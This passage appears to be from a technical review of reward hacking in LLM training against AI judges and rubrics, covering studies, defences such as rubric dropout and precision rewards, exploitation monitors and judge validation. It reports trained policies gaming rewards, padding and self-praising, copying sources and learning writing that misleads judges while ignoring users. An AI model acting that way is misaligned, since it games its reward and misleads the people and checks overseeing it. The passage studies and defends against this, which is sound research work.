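Researchers can also detect exploitation from training logs. Wang and colleagues tested this on runs from their experiments with artificial bonuses for irrelevant features, because they knew when the exploitation began in those runs. They built an LLM agent that read the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the size or cause of the bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, looked for a pattern that had spread, and then narrowed down when the pattern started.

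The best version of the monitor detected exploitation in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimate of when the exploitation began was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. Each run had only one artificial bias, so mixed natural biases could be harder to detect.

The harm from rewarding self-praise does not show up on every benchmark. In Wang and colleagues' medical runs, training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In their instruction-following runs, the self-praising model got worse on the strict test, but its score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5, on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares whole answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the LLM judge shared some of the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

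### How far the reference judges can be trusted

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, on which a perfect match scores 100. It averages a judge's accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judges (range of three) | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
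| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the reference judges did. When the strong judge and the reference judges disagree, the reference judges may be wrong, so the steady exploitation rates of 15% to 28% probably include some of their errors. It is harder to explain the rise in exploitation under the weak judge by such errors, because the reference judges would have had to become harsher or less accurate as training went on.

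That remains possible, because the experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not the trained policy's long answers. Expert verdicts are also an imperfect standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases.

The experts also judged individual criteria, not whole answers. The finding that the original model's answers were better overall therefore rests only on AI judges, and a panel of them may or may not be a good substitute for people. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model per setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. The three-seed experiment in "Scoring Higher, Answering Worse" makes chance an unlikely explanation for the medical result, but an AI judge scored that experiment too.

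### Leaving out criteria at random

Several groups tried to fix these problems in 2026. Yang, Guo and colleagues used dropout, which removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge scores all the answers to a question with the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Tests always use the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

The researchers reason that dropout makes the reward noisier for tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 8 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of eight criteria. With half the criteria removed at random, both leads average 4 points, but the first lead is either 8 or 0, while the second usually stays between 2 and 6. The researchers offer this as intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

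The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. With no criteria removed, the largest model's reference score on a hard set of HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. Removing about half the criteria raised the average reference score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on a science benchmark.

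Dropout barely changed the best score reached during training in medicine, and raised it only from 67.5% to 69.8% in science. It mainly slows the decline after the peak. A developer who stopped the ordinary science run at its peak would have a better model than one who kept training with dropout, but would need a trusted reference score to know when to stop.

Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Most settings had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Dropout also can't add a criterion missing from the rubric.

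### Penalising unnecessary and false content

Ryu and colleagues changed what the reward measures. An ordinary rubric score resembles recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. They added a precision score, which is the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. In its simplest form, the combined reward is:

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

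An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.2 gets a score of 0.33, while an answer with 0.6 for each gets 0.6. A policy therefore can't make up for padding by covering more criteria.

The table shows results for medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The win rate is against the untrained model, without the rubric.

| Reward used in training | Rubric score | Win rate | Length relative to untrained model |
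|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 3.8 times |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 times |
| More weight on avoiding faults | 36.4% | 8.5% | 3.7 times |
| Precision and recall combined | 32.5% | 68.0% | 1.5 times |

The two added criteria were that an answer contain no unnecessary content and no false claims. They may not have worked because each is marked pass or fail for the whole answer. If every draft contains some padding, every draft fails the first criterion, and the policy learns nothing about which has less. Putting more weight on avoiding faults also had little effect, so the balance of weights alone probably doesn't explain the problem.

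Mahmoud and colleagues wrote the prompt that produced the 68.0%, and it rewards much the same qualities as the new precision score. The model did even better under the alternative prompt, at 84.8%, but no people compared the answers.

The method also depends on the rubric to determine which sentences are necessary. If the rubric's author forgot an important warning, an answer that includes the warning would lose points, whereas under an ordinary rubric the warning would not affect the score.

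### Criteria that must hold together

"Scoring Higher, Answering Worse" attributes much of the problem to adding up credit for individual criteria, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy extras. Its method, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. A reminder to drink fluids then earns nothing if the answer gets the decision about emergency care in the same group wrong. Each group also has a clause naming a serious failure that cancels the group's credit.

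On the physicians' criteria, ProRubric scored 36.8, compared with 26.0 for ordinary rubric training. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave 34.9. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric, at 36.7.

Other changes did little to restore the score. A lower length limit made answers 42% shorter but left the score at 27.1, and new weights gave 25.3. A KL penalty restored the score only when strong enough to stop most of the learning, which fits what Gao and colleagues found.

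All these models remained far below the untrained model's 54.1. An answer can still earn credit from one group while failing another. ProRubric's answers were also still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

### Finding missing criteria before training

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before a policy exploits them. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one LLM to write a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second to confirm the defect, and a third to revise the rubric to catch it. In their example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The revised rubric also requires the correct location.

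Scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better answer in 77.1% of pairs where it was already known, compared with 70.1% for rubrics an LLM wrote in one attempt. Policies trained on the revised rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 tests. Because an LLM decides what counts as a defect, this process will miss faults that matter to people but the LLM doesn't recognise.

*ClinAlign* (2026) instead bases its rubrics on physicians' preferences. For each of 7,034 medical questions, three physicians chose between two answers. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria to fit the majority's choice, and two physicians had to approve each rubric before it was final. The three physicians were unanimous on only 55.2% of the questions. For the rest, the rubric reflects a choice that one of the three disagreed with.

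## Using a stronger AI judge in place of people

Few research teams can pay three physicians to compare answers to thousands of questions, so many take their reference score from a stronger model instead. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022, and Mahmoud and colleagues did it with three frontier judges. In their experiments with rubric dropout, Yang and colleagues paid about 20 times as much per token for the reference judge as for the training judge, so they ran it only every 20 steps. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) saves more by using GPT-5-mini for the proxy score and part of the reference score, with GPT-5 supplying the rest.

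The risk is that a policy in training finds mistakes that both judges make.

### High scores for answers nobody wanted

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring train better policies than judges that score straight away. Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores. They trained the non-reasoning judges to predict the score directly, and the reasoning judges first to imitate the reference's written reasoning and then to match its scores. They then trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

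Policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received nearly the maximum score from those judges, while their reference score rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even a 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. One policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared its answers with a baseline model's. Its win rate on creative writing was 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3.

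The researchers read 100 of this policy's outputs and found that it was not doing what users had asked. It had learned a way of writing that misled the judge into giving high marks, and used it consistently across the sample. The researchers rewrote the reference's instructions several times but could not prevent this. The same writing also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training and compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. It worked less well on the benchmark's harder prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%. But a second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, misled GPT-4.1 on both sets of prompts, scoring 90.8% and 86.2%.

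Liu and colleagues had also measured how well each judge agreed with the reference on a fixed set of 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference | 89.7 | Fell |
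| 8B, reasoning, did not imitate the reference | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the reference | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the reference | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Nobody could have predicted from the agreement figures which policies would score well. In these five cases, policies scored well when the judge had learned to reason as the reference does. Judges that imitated a much briefer form of its reasoning did worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that such detailed supervision makes a judge more effective. Another possible explanation is that a judge that imitates the reference's reasoning inherits its blind spots, so a policy that learns to mislead one also misleads the other. The experiment can't show how much each explanation contributes, but a policy that ignored its users ranked among the best on the reference score.

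### What an answer key adds

Unlike creative writing, many factual questions have an answer key, which doesn't depend on any model's opinion. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, used one to audit systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Developers often grade such systems with a "faithfulness" judge, which checks whether the source text supports the answer without knowing the right answer. Nagori trained models on simple measures of word overlap that stand in for such a judge's criteria, and the models learned to copy the source.

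A copied passage agrees with its source, so a faithfulness judge would rate it highly. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the trained models' own stated answers had an accuracy of 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the original model. Across twelve retrained policies, more copying went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.74). Copying did harm when it replaced the answer, but a policy that stated its answer before copying still gave the reader that answer, followed by unnecessary text.

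RAGAS, a tool that computes a faithfulness score, returned no score for 28 to 41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions. An average that silently leaves out a third of the answers is hard to interpret, so a developer should also track the share of unscored answers. Nagori also found that a penalty for bad formatting, a common defence against gaming, can backfire. The copy rate reached 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 when the only defence was a cleaning step.

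Faithfulness scores can also be too low. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot, notes that RAGAS treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, even when the documents don't contain the answer and that reply is correct.

Giving a judge the answer key can make its accuracy estimates much closer to the truth. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about solar cells, where the true accuracy of the answers was 20.4%. A judge that could see the key estimated 20.1%. Without the key, a 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 46% of the wrong answers and estimated an accuracy of 48.4%, while an 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 58% of them and estimated 62.1%.

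An answer key can also reveal a decline in accuracy during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned separate credit for searching, citing sources and formatting its answers properly. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of answers that matched the key fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

But an answer key can't be used to check anything it doesn't record. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models had to make a decision and explain it, and the researchers could compute an exact score for each explanation. A reward based only on the decision reached its maximum almost at once and gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. A reward that also included a judgment of the explanation ended at 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

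### When a growing gap is evidence of harm

Without a key, a developer may have only two curves to go by, the training judge's score and the reference score. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't make these curves diverge. To see why, let Q be the average true quality of the policy's answers at some point in training, and let each judge's average score be Q plus an average error:

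training judge's score = Q + a

reference score = Q + b

The gap between the scores is a − b. If b stays constant, however large it is, any fall in the reference score is a real fall in quality, and a wider gap means that a has grown. For example, a reference judge that is always one point too generous still shows whether quality is rising or falling.

The argument holds for a constant offset, but b can change even if the reference judge applies the same rule throughout. Suppose the judge always adds 2 points to an answer with bullet points. If 20% of the policy's answers have bullet points at the start of training, b is 0.4. If training raises that share to 90%, b rises to 1.8.

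The next table uses invented scores out of 10 to show what a developer might see.

| What has happened | True quality | Training judge | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| The policy exploits an error that only the training judge makes | 4 | 8 | 4.5 |
| The policy exploits an error that both judges make | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| The policy improves, but in a style that the reference underrates | 6 | 7 | 4.5 |

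If both judges make the error, the reference score rises by 2 points while quality falls, and the gap stays at 0.5. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges seem to fit this case. If the reference judge underrates a new style, the gap widens even though the answers are better, and the reference score is 4.5, the same as when quality actually falls. A widening gap is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a steady gap is only weak evidence that quality hasn't fallen.

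Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves can't rule out that the reference judge's errors change with the policy, so they also examined the policy's answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. This evidence supports the reference judge's verdict without relying on that judge's scores.

### Errors that judges share

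Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each get 10% of answers wrong, independently, a majority vote gets 2.8% wrong. If all three fail on the same answers, the vote still gets 10% wrong, and their agreement adds no information. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, therefore recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

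Judges from different companies can still share preferences. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of twelve judges, two judges from the same model family agreed about as much as two from different families. This comparison covers all verdicts, though, including any verdicts on which the judges agreed because both were right.

Wang tested shared errors more directly, using wrong solutions to school mathematics problems that had fooled Qwen judges during training. A small Llama judge that had played no part in the training graded the same solutions. On Wang's scale, 0 means that these solutions fooled the Llama judge no more often than ordinary wrong ones did, and 1 means that it accepted all of them. The result was 0.05 or below for solutions that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, and between 0.07 and 0.36 for those that had fooled the two stronger ones. However, some of the solutions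 counted as fooling the strongest judge were correct, and the answer-checking program had misread them. A second judge may thus be most useful against tricks that work only on a weak judge, since solutions that fool a stronger judge are more likely to fool another judge too.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models trained against their own judgments and concluded that a judge's verdict on an answer it is shown does not necessarily reflect whether the answer is correct. According to Wang's summary, the errors in Zhou's experiments transferred across judge families.

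*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found less cause for concern, with no robust evidence that judges broadly missed planted errors in answers from their own model. The researchers inserted contradictions into source passages, had models answer from the altered text, and asked judges to check the answers against the original. However, these errors came from altered documents, not from a policy trained against the judges. Shared blind spots could still be common among the mistakes that a policy learns in training, even if they are rare among ordinary mistakes.

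### The judge's ability and its lead over the policy

A policy can mislead a judge that is far more capable than it is, as the 8-billion-parameter policy did with both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. Wang asked whether how quickly and deeply a policy exploits a judge depends on the judge's lead over the policy or on the judge's own ability at the task.

Wang measured a judge's ability as the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, known as the AUC. The measure for a policy was the share of problems it solved. To compare the two, Wang converted both to log odds:

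gap = log( AUC / (1 − AUC) ) − log( accuracy / (1 − accuracy) )

A 3-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.84 with a policy that solved 33% of the problems, a gap of 2.40. A 7-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.87 with a better policy that solved 61%, a gap of 1.49. The smaller judge's policy fooled it about 3.5 times sooner, although it should have taken at least as long if a wide gap protects the judge. Late in training, the smaller judge accepted 86% of wrong solutions, while the larger judge accepted 54%. A second pair of match-ups, also chosen in advance, showed a difference in the same direction.

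Across all 12 match-ups, the depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap, and only the first was clearly different from zero. This favours the judge's own ability as the explanation, but AUC is part of the gap, and 12 match-ups are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Size alone was a poor guide to the depth of exploitation, which on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.37 for a Qwen judge, 0.67 for a Llama judge and 0.85 for an OLMo judge, although all three had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

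The experiment did not properly test a judge weaker than the policy, which is the situation a developer faces when the policy is a leading model. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did. The judges also gave verdicts without reasoning first, and no policy had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

### Routine checks, and when to read the outputs

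On ordinary answers, a strong judge can be about as good as a second person. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two human reviewers and GPT-OSS-120B graded the same 100 answers to public health questions. The judge agreed with one reviewer about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Neither the reviewers nor the judge graded factual consistency reliably enough, so the researchers left it out of their later analysis. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B gave high marks to answers that ignored the user's request.

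Some routine checks don't need an expensive judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a cheap judge that gives only a decision. On ordinary preferences and on facts that a source could confirm, it came within three percentage points of a leading LLM judge at 0.36% of the cost. It fell further behind when it had to check a derivation or reject an elaborately written wrong answer. Passing its uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge kept 99% of the stronger judge's accuracy. This would probably work less well on a policy trained against the cheap judge, because such a policy learns to write answers that the judge accepts with confidence.

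The choice of reference judge can also change which model wins. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a stronger judge found many more added claims in both models' answers than a weaker judge from the same family, and the comparison between the models also changed. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that judges with similar overall accuracy differed substantially in how often they wrongly accepted or rejected a citation. Training a model on a judge's verdicts would reinforce that judge's bias.

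*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that a judge's score is valid only for the kind of system on which someone has verified the judge's independence, and elsewhere is "an extrapolation, not a measurement". By that standard, a stronger judge is enough for routine work, such as comparing two releases or spotting a sudden drop in quality, if people have checked it on similar outputs. It is not enough once a developer has optimised the policy against that judge, or against another judge trained on its verdicts. People should also read the outputs when a score jumps late in training or when a small model suddenly matches much larger ones. Both happened in the runs by Liu and colleagues.

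Reading outputs takes much less time than training. One of those runs occupied eight GPU servers for about 120 hours, while a person who spent two minutes on each of 100 outputs would finish in under three and a half hours. Reading 60 random outputs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of outputs. The chance falls to 26% for a fault that affects one output in 200, so the person checking should also read the highest-scoring outputs and those on which the judges disagree.

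## How changes to written criteria change a judge's verdicts

People often revise their idea of a good output after reading what a model produces. The criteria they wrote beforehand then no longer describe what they want, even if nobody has trained a model against the judge. When they rewrite the criteria to match their new view, the new wording can also change verdicts they were happy with.

### Criteria that change during grading

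In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners experienced in building LLM products write checks for a model's outputs. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. Using a tool named EvalGen, the participants chose criteria, many suggested by GPT-4, and graded outputs as good or bad while GPT-4 wrote several versions of each check, either as a short program or as a prompt for an LLM judge. EvalGen kept the version that best matched the participant's grades.

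The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and saw two forms of it. Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, while others reinterpreted an existing one. For example, two participants wanted the extracted names to be proper nouns and at first failed any output in which even one was not. After reading more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the names were proper nouns.

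Grades from before and after a change in criteria follow different standards. One participant admitted to marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. If a developer tests a judge against labels like these, some of the judge's apparent errors may be cases where the grader has since changed their mind.

The same words can also mean different things to different people. All the participants wanted a rule against hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both got the same program, which searched for the # character and matched only the second participant's grades. Participants rated how well their finished checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7, with ratings from 1 to 6 and an average of 3.8.

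Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. The researchers doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. A new model with different faults could lead people to change their criteria again.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, also found criteria drift. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help with nutrition or mathematics. Each person wrote criteria for three requests, then revised them after reading three answers to each. Many of the new criteria addressed faults in the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer recommended them.

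Other new criteria described what the answers contained. The experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting before reading any answers. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. Drift can move a rubric closer to what people need, or closer to what the tested models tend to produce. A developer who keeps the original criteria can at least see which ones were added after people read the outputs.

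Szymanski and colleagues gave the same task to five LLMs, whose criteria mostly repeated what was in the request or the answers and did not address missing or incorrect content. One LLM's criteria included explaining the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

People's standards can also change between rounds of rating. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measures this by having participants rate the same control ideas in both rounds. If someone gives a control idea 5 in the first round and 6 in the second, for example, the researchers subtract 1 from that person's second-round ratings of the AI's ideas. Without this correction, a developer could conclude that the model had improved when the raters had only become more generous.

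### Edits that pass the benchmark

Editing a criterion can change a judge's preferences even when the edit seems to keep the criterion's meaning. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports natural-looking edits that left judges' benchmark performance intact but cut their accuracy in the target domain by up to 27.9%. Models trained on these judges' verdicts picked up the same shift. The 27.9% drop is the worst case from a search for harmful edits, so a typical edit should reduce accuracy less.

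A benchmark average can hide such a loss. In an invented example, a developer tests a judge on 1,000 pairs of answers for which people have chosen the better one. The rubric asks for helpful answers, and the developer adds that a helpful answer "gets to the point without unnecessary caveats". This improves some verdicts on everyday questions, but on questions about medicines the judge starts to prefer answers that leave out important warnings.

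| Pairs | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines (50) | 40 (80%) | 26 (52%) |
| Everything else (950) | 760 (80%) | 774 (81%) |
| All (1,000) | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

Here the gains on other questions exactly cancel the loss on questions about medicines. Without those gains, overall accuracy would still fall only to 78.6%, a drop that is easy to dismiss as chance. If the benchmark had no questions about medicines, the loss would not appear at all. A developer who used this judge for a pharmacy's chatbot would be relying on verdicts barely more accurate than random guesses.

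### Clearer wording and human agreement

Rubric edits can also improve agreement with people, but the benefit depends on the judge. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that representative examples and extra context tended to bring LLM judges closer to human raters, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away. For one set of school essays, they added context and three examples to rubrics for five qualities, such as organisation and word choice. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on all five, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell on three and hardly changed on the other two. For word choice, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.45 to 0.55 for GPT-4o and fell from 0.55 to 0.51 for Llama.

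A developer without human labels might look for unclear criteria by finding those on which several judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this approach with five judges from three companies. They split each rubric into small criteria and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those the judges disagreed on most. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria, chosen at random, in the same way. The table shows the results for news summaries. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

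| Rubric | Agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria made the judges agree more with one another, but not detectably more with the experts. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Han and Kim's explanation is that an ambiguous criterion has several possible readings, and one cannot tell from the judges' disagreement which one the human raters had in mind, so the rewritten criteria may reflect the wrong one. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what the criteria should mean.

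The same edits had no clear effect on medical conversations or casual dialogue. In the medical data, the rewritten criteria applied to 120 of 799 cases, or 15%. A drop in accuracy of 20 percentage points on those cases would have lowered overall accuracy by only 3 points.

An edit can also fail to change verdicts that it should change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations with answers from two models and reversed the meaning of the criteria. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdicts too, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of the other's. The researchers checked the LLM-written reversed criteria by hand, but any errors they missed would make the judge look less responsive than it was.

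Negative wording may be part of the difficulty. One criterion in Han and Kim's medical data is met only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions. It correctly wrote that the answer should fail, but then recorded the criterion as met.

### One rule alone and the same rule among 57

Adding a criterion can change how a judge applies the existing ones. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The judges checked 500 conversations for violations, first with all the rules together and then with one rule at a time.

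In one conversation, a parent asks whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The AI answers that it is generally considered safe for short-term use and suggests trying it for a few weeks, without telling the parent to consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it had only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it had all 57 rules. Its reasoning for the second verdict, which Liao and colleagues published, mentioned at most "a minor concern about missing a safety disclaimer".

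To measure how often this happens, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. Breaking any one rule breaks the whole set, so a consistent judge satisfies

verdict on the full set = highest verdict on any single rule

The judges broke this equation in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations when given two rules, and in 40 to 80% when given all 57. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full set, and nearly all of these shifts were towards leniency. The judges were assessing the individual rules differently, rather than making simple errors in combining the verdicts. When they had to list a verdict for every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list.

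These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, because the researchers did not compare the verdicts with human labels. In some cases the lenient verdict may be the better one. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules such as "Be creative", which a judge may apply too strictly when given no other rules. Checking rules separately also creates more chances for false alarms. If each check wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, independently, at least one false alarm will occur in 4% of conversations with two rules and 68% with 57. These errors could therefore explain some of the growth in inconsistency. But the judges were also more lenient on rules that OpenAI ranks as most important, including one about preventing imminent harm.

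Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** Requiring a written verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency in three judges but increased it in two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.
- **Training the judge.** They trained Gemma 4 31B to make its verdict on the full set match its earlier verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%.
- **Rewriting the rules.** One LLM agent revised the rules while another searched for ambiguous cases. The two best revisions made verdicts consistent in 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations where they had not been, and made them inconsistent in 4.0%. Both revisions stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

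Training and rewriting both reduced the problem, but neither removed it. A developer can keep neighbouring rules from influencing a verdict by checking each rule separately, but 57 rules then require 57 calls to the judge. Grading several criteria in one call made Plesner and colleagues' cheap judge even cheaper, but doing so can also change a judge's verdicts.

### Re-testing after each edit

A developer should treat a judge with an edited rubric as a new judge, even if the underlying model is the same. That applies to rewording a criterion, adding a missing penalty or changing how many criteria the judge sees at once. The developer should then test the new judge on human-labelled cases from the domain where it will be used, and check every criterion, not just the one that changed. If the people who wrote the labels have since changed their standards, they need to grade the affected cases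 again.

The test cases should include recent ones that weren't used to write the edit. In one of Kleinkop and colleagues' experiments on customer-service conversations, an LLM repeatedly rewrote a judge's rubric to fit recent human scores. This cut the judge's average error by 58% compared with the original prompt. When the mix of cases changed abruptly, the rewritten version's error was 12% higher than the original's. After further rewrites, its error was again lower than the original's by the end, but by only 25%.

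Some verdicts change between runs even with identical wording. In Han and Kim's experiment, repeat scores for the same news summary differed 2.2% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 24.6% of the time for GPT-6 Luna. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore measures each judge's agreement with itself both when a request is reworded and when it is repeated unchanged. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did on all four tasks. A developer can make the same comparison by running the old rubric twice and the new one once. If the two old-rubric runs differ on 5% of cases, and the old and new rubrics differ on 12%, the edit probably accounts for about 7 percentage points of the difference. The next section covers how many labelled cases such a test needs and how to correct for the judge's errors.

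Finally, someone should read the cases where the verdict reversed. In the example about medicines, overall accuracy stayed at 80%, but 28 verdicts changed. A person spending two minutes on each case could read all 28 in under an hour. Half would be questions about medicines, and in each the judge would now prefer the answer without the warning.

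## Testing a judge against human labels

To test a judge, a developer has people label a sample of the outputs the judge has scored, then compares their labels with the judge's. The result is easy to misread, because a judge can agree with people on 95% of outputs and still miss most of the bad ones, and its measured error rates can be badly out of date after a round of training.

### Setting up the check

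The raters should be the principals, or people who share their standards. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were statistically reliable, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the gap. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, and making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The two groups apparently had different ideas of a good summary, so a developer's claim that a judge agrees with humans means little unless it specifies which humans.

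*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. Thirteen used no experts to validate the judge, and the median study used three.

The developer should pick the outputs at random from the current policy's answers to real user requests. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that an estimate can be biased if either the raters or the outputs differ from those at deployment. Its partial remedy is to prompt an LLM to rate outputs as people from particular social groups would, then combine these imperfect ratings with the human ones.

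Raters should not see the judge's verdict, because they may defer to it. In *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write bug-finding tools, three people labelled 600 items without seeing the judge's labels or reasons or knowing which model had done the work. Their majority label matched the judge's on 556. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, raters worked from the judge's textual evidence. They agreed with the judge on 82.6% of verdicts and with one another on 79.3%. The judge may have been as good as another rater, but if the evidence left something out, the raters and the judge would have made the same mistake.

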